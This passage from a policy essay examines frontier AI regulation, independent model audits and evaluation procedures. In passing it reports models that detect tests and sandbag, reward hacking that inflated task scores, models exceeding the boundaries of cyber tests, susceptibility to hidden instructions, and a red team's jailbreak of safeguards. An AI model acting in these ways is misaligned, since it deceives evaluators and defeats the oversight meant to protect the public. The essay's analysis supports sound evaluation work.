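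Courts could still hold developers liable for harms they failed to prevent, but it is unclear to what extent. Narayanan and Kapoor, who want most defences placed outside the model, say that how to allocate liability for misuse is not well understood. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* would have judges in negligence cases consider whether a defendant took good-faith precautions in line with best practice for its industry and size. A judge would then need evidence of what best practice was and whether the company had followed it. Brundage and colleagues think audits could provide some of that evidence before any harm occurs. Relying on liability would therefore give auditors more work.

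Despite the slogan "regulate use", the roadmap also leaves room for testing models themselves. One option it offers Congress is to direct a federal technical office to identify, test and benchmark models' national-security capabilities, including the ability to help with chemical or biological attacks and to evade human control. It does not propose requiring models to pass such tests before release. Much of the dispute between a16z and Anthropic is therefore about whether testing should be compulsory, who should do it and what should happen after a bad result.

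Obernolte's position also allows for testing. He wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to build a "regulatory toolbox" for sector regulators. In July 2026 he introduced a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require independent audits at the largest developers. The announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), presents the bill as a way to deal with catastrophic risk. He had argued for sectoral regulation five months earlier and evidently saw no contradiction in adding company-level checks.

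Whether use-based rules burden innovation less, as their supporters also say, depends on what the rules require. HB 1709, a Texas bill under serious consideration until March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs or services. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They feared that such paperwork would slow the spread of useful applications. This is a fair criticism of HB 1709, but it does not apply to Perault's proposal to enforce laws that companies must already obey.

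Anthropic's objection to rules based on use is more practical. It concedes that distinguishing between uses may make sense for products businesses build on its models. But consumers get a fully general product, and many business applications also let their users ask the model almost anything. Developers need hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips to train a base model, so Anthropic considers the model the easiest thing for a government to track.

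### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation, which would be based mainly on the company rather than the model or its uses. Their sample wording covers companies that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plan to in the current one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main comparison is with banking. They think frontier developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers, because AI products change quickly and a widely used AI system needs continuous monitoring to stay safe. What a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous, but a bank that fails to control its own processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. US regulators therefore supervise the bank as well as its products.

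One argument for rules on companies is that a rule about individual models would miss several dangers. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method and use it to build a powerful model of its own. An employee might sabotage a safety system. A developer might have a highly autonomous model with no special knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

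A company-level rule also avoids the need to define a "new model". Developers constantly retrain, combine and extend their models, so a law requiring a report for every new model would have to specify which changes create one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have companies report at regular intervals on major new capabilities they had discovered in any of their systems, and separately before decisions likely to add substantial capability or risk.

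The proposal would still need testing, though for a different purpose, because a company cannot report a dangerous capability that nobody has looked for. Ball and Ramakrishnan list independent safety auditors among the possible requirements, though they do not endorse any particular set. They also distinguish between what triggers regulation and what the regulation covers. For example, a law could apply to every company that has trained a model above some size, and then regulate the whole company, including its security and management.

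Brundage and colleagues, whose co-authors include Ball and Ramakrishnan, adopt the company as the most important level for audits. They give four ways in which an accurate finding about one system can mislead:

- The auditor examines the flagship product while a riskier internal model goes unchecked.
- The developer later changes the filters, tools or instructions around the tested model.
- Components that are safe separately become unsafe when someone connects them.
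- The public interface is secure, but the servers that store the weights are not.

Their proposed audits therefore cover models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. They depart from pure entity-based regulation by deciding which companies are at the frontier based on what a company's systems can do rather than what it spends. The FRONTIER Act uses company finances, which is closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach. Its independent assessments would cover a developer's governance, risk monitoring and safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

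One objection to entity-based rules is that companies could divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with such tricks in banking and labour law, and that evasion would be obvious because few firms can claim to be at the frontier. They accept that if dangerous capabilities reach many smaller developers, regulating the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for the rest.

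### Which developers would the rules catch?

Legislators have disagreed more about what rules for frontier AI should cover than about what they should require. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American and international frameworks and finds that they share measures such as risk assessment and transparency but differ in what they govern.

Training compute was an attractive measure when developers improved their models mainly by training them on more data with more chips. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could track those resources and predict roughly what the next model could do, using scaling laws that relate the size of a training run to the resulting performance. The burden of regulation would also fall on large companies that could afford it. But Caputo saw growing evidence that this period was ending.

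OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, showed that a threshold based on training computation can miss capable models. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to train the model to work through a problem before replying. Such a model often does better with more time and computing power while answering, but that extra computation doesn't count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan judged that the smaller o1-mini was almost certainly below 10²⁶ training operations, although it outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both fields within months. A threshold for single models also doesn't account for a developer running dozens of small models together on one task.

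Training after the initial run makes the count of operations less certain. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates that this later training had grown from about 1% of the total to between 10% and 20%. If the initial run takes 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations and later training accounts for 10% of the total, the total is about 9.4 × 10²⁵, just under a 10²⁶ threshold. If later training accounts for 20%, the total is about 1.06 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold. California's 2025 frontier law, SB 53, counts computing power used to modify or fine-tune a model, according to JD Supra. Legislators elsewhere still have to decide whether to count failed runs or the computation used to generate artificial training data.

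A fixed threshold can also become too broad. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will cross it with models that are no longer near the frontier. SB 53 therefore requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) reports that an earlier version would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power. Updates may therefore be slow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still lists which companies to cover among the design choices facing California.

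Every trigger lets something through, as the table shows. The FRONTIER Act figures come from an analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation.

| Rule or proposal | What it covers | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | A capable smaller model, until the Commission designates it |
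| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a computing cost of at least $100 million | A smaller model that reasons at length |
| California SB 53, stricter tier | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue over $500 million | A well-funded developer with few sales |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | Companies spending over $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development | A cheaper developer just behind the frontier |
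| FRONTIER Act, independent assessment | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years | A heavily funded company with no product yet |
| Brundage and colleagues' definition | Systems no more than a year behind the best on general tests | A specialised biology model with poor general scores |

Revenue mostly measures a company's ability to pay for compliance. It is a poor measure of danger, since a developer can train a powerful model before selling anything. A threshold based on research spending would cover that developer earlier, unless the law also requires high revenue, as the FRONTIER Act does. Legislators could instead base the threshold on dangerous capabilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would then have a reason to avoid looking for them.

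The argument for high financial thresholds is that they spare small firms. Perault says large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance while start-ups cannot, and a16z's recommendations for the National AI Action Plan add that some start-ups have no lawyer at all. This plausibly explains who would struggle, but Perault doesn't estimate what compliance would cost. The concern about start-ups also has little direct force against a rule that starts at $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

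The objection that testing burdens small companies applies more strongly to broad rules, or to narrow rules that become broad as computing gets cheaper. Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might abandon a product because they can't afford even a basic audit. Anthropic's proposed fast screen would help these start-ups only if it was cheap and rarely produced false alarms.

### What can testing do once the weights are public?

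Open-weight models fit badly into all of these schemes. Once a developer has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies, monitor everyone who runs them or make users keep the safeguards. Because someone can train the model further to stop it refusing, a test of how often the published version refuses is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could get from it.

Testing is most useful before a model's weights are published, when a bad result can still persuade the developer to withhold them. Evaluators also need to test versions trained to be dangerous. OpenAI did something like this for its open-weight model gpt-oss. According to Brundage and colleagues, the company fine-tuned the model to increase certain dangerous capabilities, and outside reviewers criticised drafts of the resulting risk assessment and recommended changes.

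Testing is still worthwhile after a model's weights are published, and access is easier because evaluators no longer need the developer's permission to study them. A bank supervisor could examine the model behind a lending tool, and software firms could find out which attacks to prepare for. But the results can only help people defend themselves, since testing cannot remove the model from an attacker's computer.

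The risk added by openly releasing a model depends on the type of misuse. Narayanan, Kapoor and others compared open models with existing models and other technology. They found little added risk from automated searches for software flaws, but substantial added risk from nonconsensual sexual images. The finding on software flaws dates from 2024 or earlier and needs rechecking, because Ziosi reports that by late 2026 AI models had found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities.

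Anthropic says regulation should neither favour nor disfavour open weights and should apply the same empirical tests to every model. But failing a test would have different consequences for open and closed models. If a closed model fails, its developer can add monitoring or limit access. The developer of an open model can do neither after release, so a failure may mean not publishing the model at all. The investor a16z argues in *How Should AI Be Regulated?* that regulatory uncertainty already discourages open releases and pushes developers towards Chinese open models. National rules would have limited reach over these Chinese models. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no third-party testing of Chinese systems before deployment, and their own auditing framework largely excludes open-weight models.

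Ball and Ramakrishnan consider strict controls on possessing and using powerful models if dangerous capabilities spread widely, but they worry about the effect on personal liberty and doubt the controls would work without international coordination. They are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure against attack. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar recommendation for different reasons, since they would put most defences at the target whether or not a model's weights are public.

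### Disputes about facts and disputes about burdens

Several of these disagreements are about facts. People could settle them, at least for a time, by measuring how much a model helps an attacker compared with existing tools, how often account monitoring catches misuse, what an audit costs a company of a given size, and how long a dangerous capability takes to spread from the most expensive models to cheap ones. A rule for the largest companies covers most of the danger while defenders prepare if that spread takes years, but gives them little time if it takes months.

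Even if everyone accepted the same measurements, they would still disagree about who should be responsible for preventing harm. Perault wants the person who misuses AI to bear the responsibility, and opposes making start-ups pay for precautions against other people's crimes. HB 1709 would have put much of the work on businesses that use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that defences outside the model also burden the public, who must, for example, learn to doubt every realistic photograph. They think developers should morally bear some of that burden because they profit from the technology, but know of no legal tool that would make them do so.

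Legislators face a similar choice when they set a threshold for audits. A threshold that is too low makes harmless start-ups pay for unnecessary audits, and one that is too high exposes the public to dangerous models that nobody independent has examined. Better tests would make both mistakes rarer, but legislators would still have to decide which one they would rather risk.

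## What would independent testing add to sector regulators and to companies' own tests?

Supporters of independent testing want evaluators to examine the model itself, which all its users share, and sector regulators to keep judging whether each product is fit for its purpose. In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic proposed a similar division for American law. If Congress creates a strict federal regime for catastrophic AI risks, Anthropic wants it to override state law only on matters the regime covers, such as testing models for those risks and licensing the evaluators. Other state AI laws would stay in force, and people could still bring ordinary lawsuits.

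### Who could use the results?

Suppose an evaluator tests the model that the hospital, the bank and the attacker all use, and makes four findings. The table shows who could act on each finding and what they would still have to find out.

| Finding about the model | Who could act on it | What they would still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| It misreads second-language text more often than other text | Developer, hospital's supplier, bank | Whether the assistant omits symptoms that matter to doctors, and whether the lending tool treats some applicants unfairly |
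| It sometimes obeys instructions hidden in a document | Developer, hospital's supplier, bank | Whether an outsider could get such a document into the product, and what the product could then do |
| It can break into a simulated company network | Developer, security agencies, supervisors of likely targets | Whether real banks and hospitals could withstand the same attack |
| A known trick defeats its refusals | Developer, security agencies | Whether the developer's account monitoring would catch someone using the trick |

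The evaluator could not fill in the last column by testing the model alone, because the answers depend on the hospital's patients, the bank's data and the people who read the model's output. The break-in result would matter to the bank's supervisor even if the bank never used the model, because the bank is an obvious target.

How much the hospital gains depends on what the evaluator measures. In its 2024 proposal, Anthropic wanted outside scrutiny of harmful discrimination, election integrity and national security, but it singled out national security as an area where third-party tests already seemed helpful. An evaluator who tested only whether a model helps with weapons and hacking could not tell the hospital's supplier how well it handles second-language text.

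Evaluators also can't give everyone the same report, because describing how to get past the model's refusals would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest a summarised or redacted version for outsiders and a full one for the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. A health regulator that received only the public version might learn that the model had passed, but not how it handles the kind of text the hospital's patients write.

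### Why not rely on the developer?

Developers know their own models best because they have full access and can test a model throughout its training. Brundage and colleagues accept that outside evaluators put in only a fraction of the effort of the most sophisticated internal teams. Independent tests are therefore often less thorough than the developer's own at present, so the case for them has to rest on something other than thoroughness.

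Supporters of independent testing mainly point to developers' incentives. A developer chooses which tests to run, what counts as passing and whether to release the model, all while its competitors are releasing theirs. Even if nobody falsifies a result, managers may hurry the safety team, and colleagues who have worked on a model for a year may find it hard to imagine how it could fail. In 2024 Anthropic's policy committed the company to deploy only models that passed its safety tests, but Anthropic still called this kind of testing "insufficient" because a single private company made the decisions.

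If a new attack defeats one company's safeguard, an outside evaluator who works with several companies can also check whether the others have the same weakness. This benefit is smaller if only some developers take part. Brundage and colleagues add that those who do would bear costs that their less careful competitors avoid.

Developers describe their tests in documents called system cards. Publishing more in them would help, but probably not enough, because some of what developers leave out should stay secret. For instance, companies withhold details of how they think someone might use a model to make a chemical or biological weapon. Without those details, a reader can't judge whether the tests covered the most likely routes. Most readers also couldn't interpret the raw results. An auditor could read the confidential material and report whether the published summary was fair. Brundage and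 colleagues compare the system card to a company's financial statements, which management prepares and an outsider then checks.

Auditing a company's claims is useful only if the claims are substantive. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer that claims only to have thought about safety before deploying a system. An auditor could confirm this without learning whether the system was safe, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply outside standards as well as check the company's own statements.

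Confidential audits also require the public to trust someone else's summary. On September 29, 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included independent external assessment of their controls. The National Law Review endorses the principle that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls, but points out that the accord does not require the companies to publish the audit reports. If they don't, outsiders may have to rely on the companies' own accounts of what the auditors found.

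### Lessons from boilers, aircraft and accounts

Other industries often accepted independent checks only after a disaster. For example, after a drug called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, the United States began requiring medicines to be approved before sale. Supporters of AI testing hope to build institutions for independent checks before a disaster, and they borrow from industries that already have them.

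*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) opens with a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 that killed one person and injured several. A qualified technician could have spotted the fault, but regular inspections were not yet common. In response, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the German inspection bodies that now test everything from vehicles to medical devices. The story shows that businesses can pool their resources to create a competent inspectorate without waiting for the state.

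Boiler owners had a direct interest in inspection, though, because an explosion would wreck their own premises. A frontier developer may lose little when someone uses its model to break into another company. Insurance worked for boilers partly because each accident was local. Koivula and Tlaie want insurers to reward AI developers who accept independent assessment, but admit that this will be difficult when the potential losses are systemic and global.

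Unlike a boiler, a model might also recognise that someone is testing it and behave differently, or do badly on purpose. In a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the difficulty of protecting evaluations from deception as the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests.

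The boiler precedent supports independent inspection in general more than it supports testing models. An inspector examined a particular boiler where it was used, which is closer to checking the hospital's assistant on a ward than to testing the model behind it.

Aviation has a division of labour more like the one proposed for AI, with authorities overseeing aircraft design, manufacture, operation and maintenance. A flaw in a design affects every aircraft built to it, much as a flaw in a model can affect every product that uses the model. But approving a design doesn't show that an airline maintains its aircraft properly.

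Aircraft designs stay the same long enough that a certificate still applies years later. AI developers update their models far more often, and an update can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody notices at first. According to Brundage and colleagues, there is no consensus on how large a change should require recertification.

Aviation also has standards that auditors learn and apply. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on AI audits, notes that third-party auditors in the US certification system must complete training in AS9100, an aerospace quality-management standard. The AI literature it covers contains more than 28 approaches to auditing, aimed at 33 different qualities. Fewer than 5% of the studies refer to an established standard or certification, and over half don't specify the auditor's role. About two-thirds of the audits are concepts or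 proposals, so the figures partly reflect how new the field is. They also describe research papers, and working evaluators may be more consistent.

Accident records also matter, because they let engineers compare what they expected from a design with what happened in service. Aviation leaders supported federal certification in 1926 because they thought their industry could not reach its commercial potential without it, and standards rose considerably after accidents such as the Grand Canyon crash of 1956. Airlines and manufacturers must report accidents and major incidents. Evaluators of frontier models have no comparable record. They can say that one model did better than another on a test, but not how much the better result reduces the chance of a serious accident.

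Despite these advantages, aircraft certification failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. By then the US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, according to Brundage and colleagues. In internal surveys of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, 39% reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. A 2020 law limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

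The 737 MAX is a warning for any AI regime in which outside evaluators mostly review the developer's own results. Evaluators who cannot design and run their own tests may end up approving whatever the developer submits, even if the law defines them as independent.

Financial auditing is the closest precedent for auditing a developer, as opposed to testing its models. Outside auditors examine a company's most sensitive records and publish a conclusion that investors use. They check particular figures and the internal controls meant to keep those figures accurate. An AI auditor could likewise check a developer's claims and the controls behind them.

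Financial auditors, however, apply detailed rules that companies know in advance, and they can express most of their findings in money. The danger of a model has no equivalent unit. Brundage and colleagues say that there are not yet any universally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI that are detailed enough to use. Even with agreed rules, financial auditors have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud. The board that inspects US audit firms has repeatedly criticised them for following procedures so mechanically that they risk missing larger problems.

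The precedents make a good case that independent inspection can work and can help an industry grow. They give much less reason to expect that a certificate for a frontier model would soon be as informative as one for an aircraft design, because evaluators are still learning what a failure looks like, which boiler inspectors and aircraft engineers already knew.

### Mistaking a pass for proof of safety

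Financial auditors promise only reasonable assurance, but many people think a clean audit guarantees that there was no fraud. The profession calls this difference the "expectations gap". People could easily misread AI testing in a similar way. A hospital manager who reads that independent evaluators have tested a model may conclude that an assistant built on it is safe for patients.

A published error rate could mislead a hospital even if the evaluators did everything right. Suppose they find that a model omits an important fact from 1% of the documents it summarises, and they pass it. Second-language writers wrote 10% of the test documents, and the model omitted an important fact from 5.5% of those and 0.5% of the rest, which averages out at 1%. If second-language writers produce half of the hospital's records, the same model will omit an important fact from 3% of them, three times the published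 rate.

The benefits claimed for independent audits may also make over-reliance on them more likely. Brundage and colleagues say that businesses and government agencies could rely on shared assessments instead of evaluating frontier systems themselves, and that an audit could help them defend against a negligence claim. Both would help a small hospital without AI specialists in particular, but they also give the hospital a reason to stop checking once it has the certificate. A regulator or court could weaken that incentive by asking what the hospital did to test its own use of the assistant.

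A well-written report would make the mistake less likely. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state which risks they examined, what they left out and why, including whether the developer refused them access. The report should also give the level of assurance and any reservations. Each certification should name the model version, the safeguards in place and how customers access the model, and should specify which changes would require a new assessment. If the developer made such a change, the certification would be downgraded or flagged until someone had reviewed it.

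For the hospital, the most useful part of a report might be its description of the testing's limits. The evaluators could report, for example, that they tested only English text written by native speakers, used no patient records, and examined a version that the developer has since replaced. The supplier's engineers would then know which tests they still had to run.

Stating a test's limits probably won't be enough to stop people from reading too much into its result. In finance, people still expect more from audits than auditors' modest formal mandate covers, and a busy buyer may read only the conclusion. Sector regulators can do more to prevent this mistake, because they can refuse to accept a model-level result as evidence about a particular use.

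### What have bank regulators done so far?

Banking offers a recent example of how a sector regulator might handle this. On November 4, 2026, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. The bulletin announcing it is titled *Super Intelligence* (2026) because US agencies adopted that term for AI after an executive order in October.

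In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests classifying a use by its potential consequences, how much authority the bank gives the system and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple agent that can start payments might be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Under this approach, a bank could not show that a use was low-risk just by citing a good test result for the underlying model.

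The framework has four illustrative risk tiers. According to The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC puts real-time credit decisions in the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the next. The lending tool in the example, which drafts assessments for staff, would probably belong in the second-highest tier if the bank were American. Examiners may also consider whether the bank can trace an output to a reason good enough for the notice it must send a rejected applicant. A general test of the model would be unlikely to show this, since the reason depends on the bank's lending criteria and the applicant's data.

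An independent report on an outside supplier's model could still be useful in bank supervision. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists reliance on such a model among the factors that examiners may weigh, and the OCC groups suppliers' risks with testing and internal audit under assurance. However, the OCC has not created a new duty to obtain an independent report. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes the framework's language as largely permissive, with many statements about what a bank "may" or "could" do.

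Supervisors are also still working out what testing to expect from banks. New US guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, left out generative AI in 2026. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, agreed that the older rules fitted language models badly but objected that regulators had removed them without a replacement. Examiners would still ask how a bank tested and monitored its generative AI. The OCC's framework gives examiners a list of things to consider but does not make them requirements.

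Financial authorities have already acted on evidence about a model's capabilities, though much of that evidence came from the developer. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave about 40 organisations access so that they could start fixing their systems. Outlook Business' *US Authorities Urge Wall Street Banks to Test Anthropic Mythos AI* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell urged large banks to use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

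Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said regulators would have to evaluate the threat from the latest AI models quickly. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, did not think a governance framework for such models existed, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the largest economies. He later asked Anthropic to brief the board's members, and the company agreed, according to Mint's *Anthropic will brief world's most powerful financial watchdog on Mythos AI*.

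These regulators used information about a model in roughly the way supporters of model-level testing propose. They were concerned about banks as targets, and they passed the warning to institutions that could fix their own systems. But Anthropic's briefing was not an independent test, because Anthropic chose what to measure and had a commercial interest in the model's reputation, although it also had reasons to warn people.

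India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, told banks and other financial firms to compare their defences with what models such as Anthropic's Mythos could do, and to prepare a plan by the end of June. Kawale and Panda (2026), in *RBI asks banks to assess AI risk gaps, draw action plan*, reported that firms had asked for controlled access to Mythos to evaluate the model and its safeguards, but were still waiting. One consultant suggested they start by testing their internet-facing systems with any capable frontier model. An independent report on Mythos could have given the firms and their regulator something to compare with Anthropic's account while they waited, though the firms would still have had to search their own systems for vulnerabilities.

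## How is a frontier model tested and audited, step by step?

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in six weeks and asks an outside evaluator whether the model could help someone break into a company's network. The evaluator has to turn this question into something a test can measure, get suitable access, test both the model and its safeguards, and interpret the scores. Published guidance from governments, developers and auditing specialists overlaps a good deal, though there is no single agreed procedure.

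### Choosing the risk and the threshold

The question "Could it help with a break-in?" is too vague to test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a guide for third-party evaluators. The guide advises them to define exactly what they want to measure before they choose any tests, and to state what they are leaving out. Here the evaluator might measure whether the model can break into a simulated company network that nobody is defending, using ordinary hacking tools and no human help. This definition limits what the evaluator can conclude about a real bank, which has staff watching for intruders.

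OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes between testing what a model can do, testing whether safeguards withstand an attack, and comparing models. An evaluator comparing models keeps the tools and budget the same for all of them, but to find the most a model can do, an evaluator should use the tools and instructions that suit it best. A comparison score can therefore understate what a model could do for a determined user.

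The evaluator and the developer also need to agree in advance which results would lead the developer to act. For example, the developer might promise to delay the release if the model completes at least half of the break-ins. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, which means writing down the questions, measurements and criteria for success before anyone sees the results. This makes it harder for either side to move the threshold afterwards. A delay is only one possible consequence. In 2024 Anthropic said that if its models could carry out complex cyberattacks, it might remove that ability from widely available versions or offer it only to customers whose identity it had checked.

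The evaluator can then choose tasks. Many public tests are too easy to distinguish between the best models, and a model may have seen the answers during training, which is less likely with private tasks. Comparing the model with people also helps the evaluator interpret its score, because a 10% success rate is far below human skill if experienced hackers manage 90%, but above it if they manage 5%.

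### Agreeing access

With black-box access, the evaluator sends requests to the model and sees its responses, much as a customer would. With white-box access, the evaluator can also examine the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a request. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as access to some of the activations or to samples of the training logs.

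The evaluator also needs a version of the model that suits the test. A model that refuses to help with hacking may still be able to do it, so measuring its ability requires a version with the safeguards removed or reduced. Measuring the safeguards requires the version customers will use.

Developers and evaluators both have confidential material to protect during a test. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to look at, keep or train on an evaluator's test material without consent, because a later model could otherwise do well just by having seen the questions. Evaluators can add distinctive markers to their tests to help detect whether a model has seen them. To protect their own secrets, developers can make evaluators work on company premises or on monitored computers. Secure hardware might eventually let both sides run a test without revealing their material to each other.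 Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for this, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Time is often the scarcest resource, and the six weeks in the example are generous. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give the non-profit SecureBio five business days to test the biology capabilities of its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and reported that it received only four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

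### Running the tests

Evaluators usually start with a few small runs to check that the software works and records everything. They then spend most of their effort on elicitation. The International Network suggests using two to five tasks to explore the model's behaviour by hand, 70% to 80% of tasks to improve the set-up, and 20% to 30% for the final score. An evaluator with 100 break-in tasks might use 4, 72 and 24 for these three purposes.

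The evaluator can rewrite the instructions, change the tools and let the model reason for longer on the 72 tuning tasks, as often as seems useful. Nobody should look at the final 24 tasks during this work, because the evaluator may otherwise find a set-up that works on those particular tasks and overestimate how well the model would do on others. The network wrote its guide mainly for simpler automated tests, but says that many of its practices also apply when a model uses tools over many steps.

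A model's performance on longer tasks depends heavily on the harness, the software that lets it use tools, keep track of its work and recover from mistakes. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated networks when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant details available. Performance also depends on the budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. When the UK AI Security Institute increased this budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance on simulated networks improved by up to 59% and was still rising. If performance is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

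OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts to break into a system and each attempt costs $50, a successful break-in costs $1,000 on average. A criminal might pay that, even though a 5% success rate sounds reassuring.

Scoring a break-in can be simple, since a program can check whether the model reached a particular file. Open-ended answers are harder to score, so evaluators often use another AI model to grade them against a detailed marking scheme. Evaluators should compare a sample of its grades with those of human experts. They should also repeat each task, because the same model may succeed once and fail the next time.

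Even a careful test can be inconclusive. If the model completes 12 of the 24 final tasks, its score is 50%, exactly the agreed threshold. But with so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%, so the evaluator can't say with any confidence which side of the threshold the model is on. A larger set of tasks would narrow the range but take more time and money, so before the testing period begins, the evaluator should work out how many tasks are needed.

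The evaluator must also keep the model within the test environment. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of cyber evaluations. Evaluators deliberately lower safeguards for some of these tests, so a poorly contained model can carry out a real attack. Cutting off internet access when a task doesn't need it reduces this risk and stops the model from looking up answers.

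### Testing the safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, says that developers' safety frameworks typically assess capabilities first and mitigations second, and that third parties can contribute to both. In the example, the evaluator now switches to the release version, with its refusals, filters on requests and answers, and any monitoring of customers' accounts. The evaluator tests whether a determined attacker could still get the help that the unrestricted version gave.

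How well a model's safeguards hold up depends on who is attacking them. Testers who type in a few hundred hostile requests may learn how the safeguards cope with casual misuse, but little about how they would cope with experts who build their own tools. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its red team found a way around them, known as a jailbreak, that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. The team then built software that applied the jailbreak automatically throughout a conversation. OpenAI wants safeguard tests to match the strongest attack that could credibly come from the people the safeguards are meant to stop. It warns that giving testers far more resources than those people would have could exaggerate the danger.

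Evaluators who find no jailbreak should describe how they searched. They can report that five specialists found none in three weeks, but they can't conclude that the safeguards are secure, because no one could have tested every possible attack. Account monitoring is especially hard for outside evaluators to assess, because they need to know whether the company noticed the attack and what its staff did next.

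### From a score to a published report

Before reporting that the model completed half of the break-ins, the evaluator has to check what happened in individual attempts. The model may have found an answer file left in the test environment. Scoring well through a shortcut like this, instead of doing the intended work, is called reward hacking. It can change a result substantially. The non-profit METR estimates how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, measuring length by the time the task takes a person. Its estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 when it stopped counting successes that came from reward hacking.

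Other problems make a model look weaker than it is. It may have refused some tasks, or a missing file may have made a task impossible. The company hosting the model may have compressed it to save money. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, which evaluators call sandbagging. Evaluators can find many of these problems most directly by reading the records of failed attempts, but there may be too many records for people to read. They can also search for refusals automatically or use another AI model to look for cheating, as long as people check a sample of its findings.

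The developer usually sees a draft of the audit report. Brundage and colleagues think developers should be able to correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions, but only at defined points and with their responses on record. Otherwise, developers could use the accuracy review to negotiate the conclusion. An arbitrator could settle any remaining disagreements.

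The developer may also fix what the evaluator found. Patricia Paskov, an auditing specialist, described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI credits tests by British and American government bodies with improvements to its systems. After a fix, the evaluator should try new attacks as well as the old ones, because the developer may have blocked one form of a jailbreak and left similar ones working.

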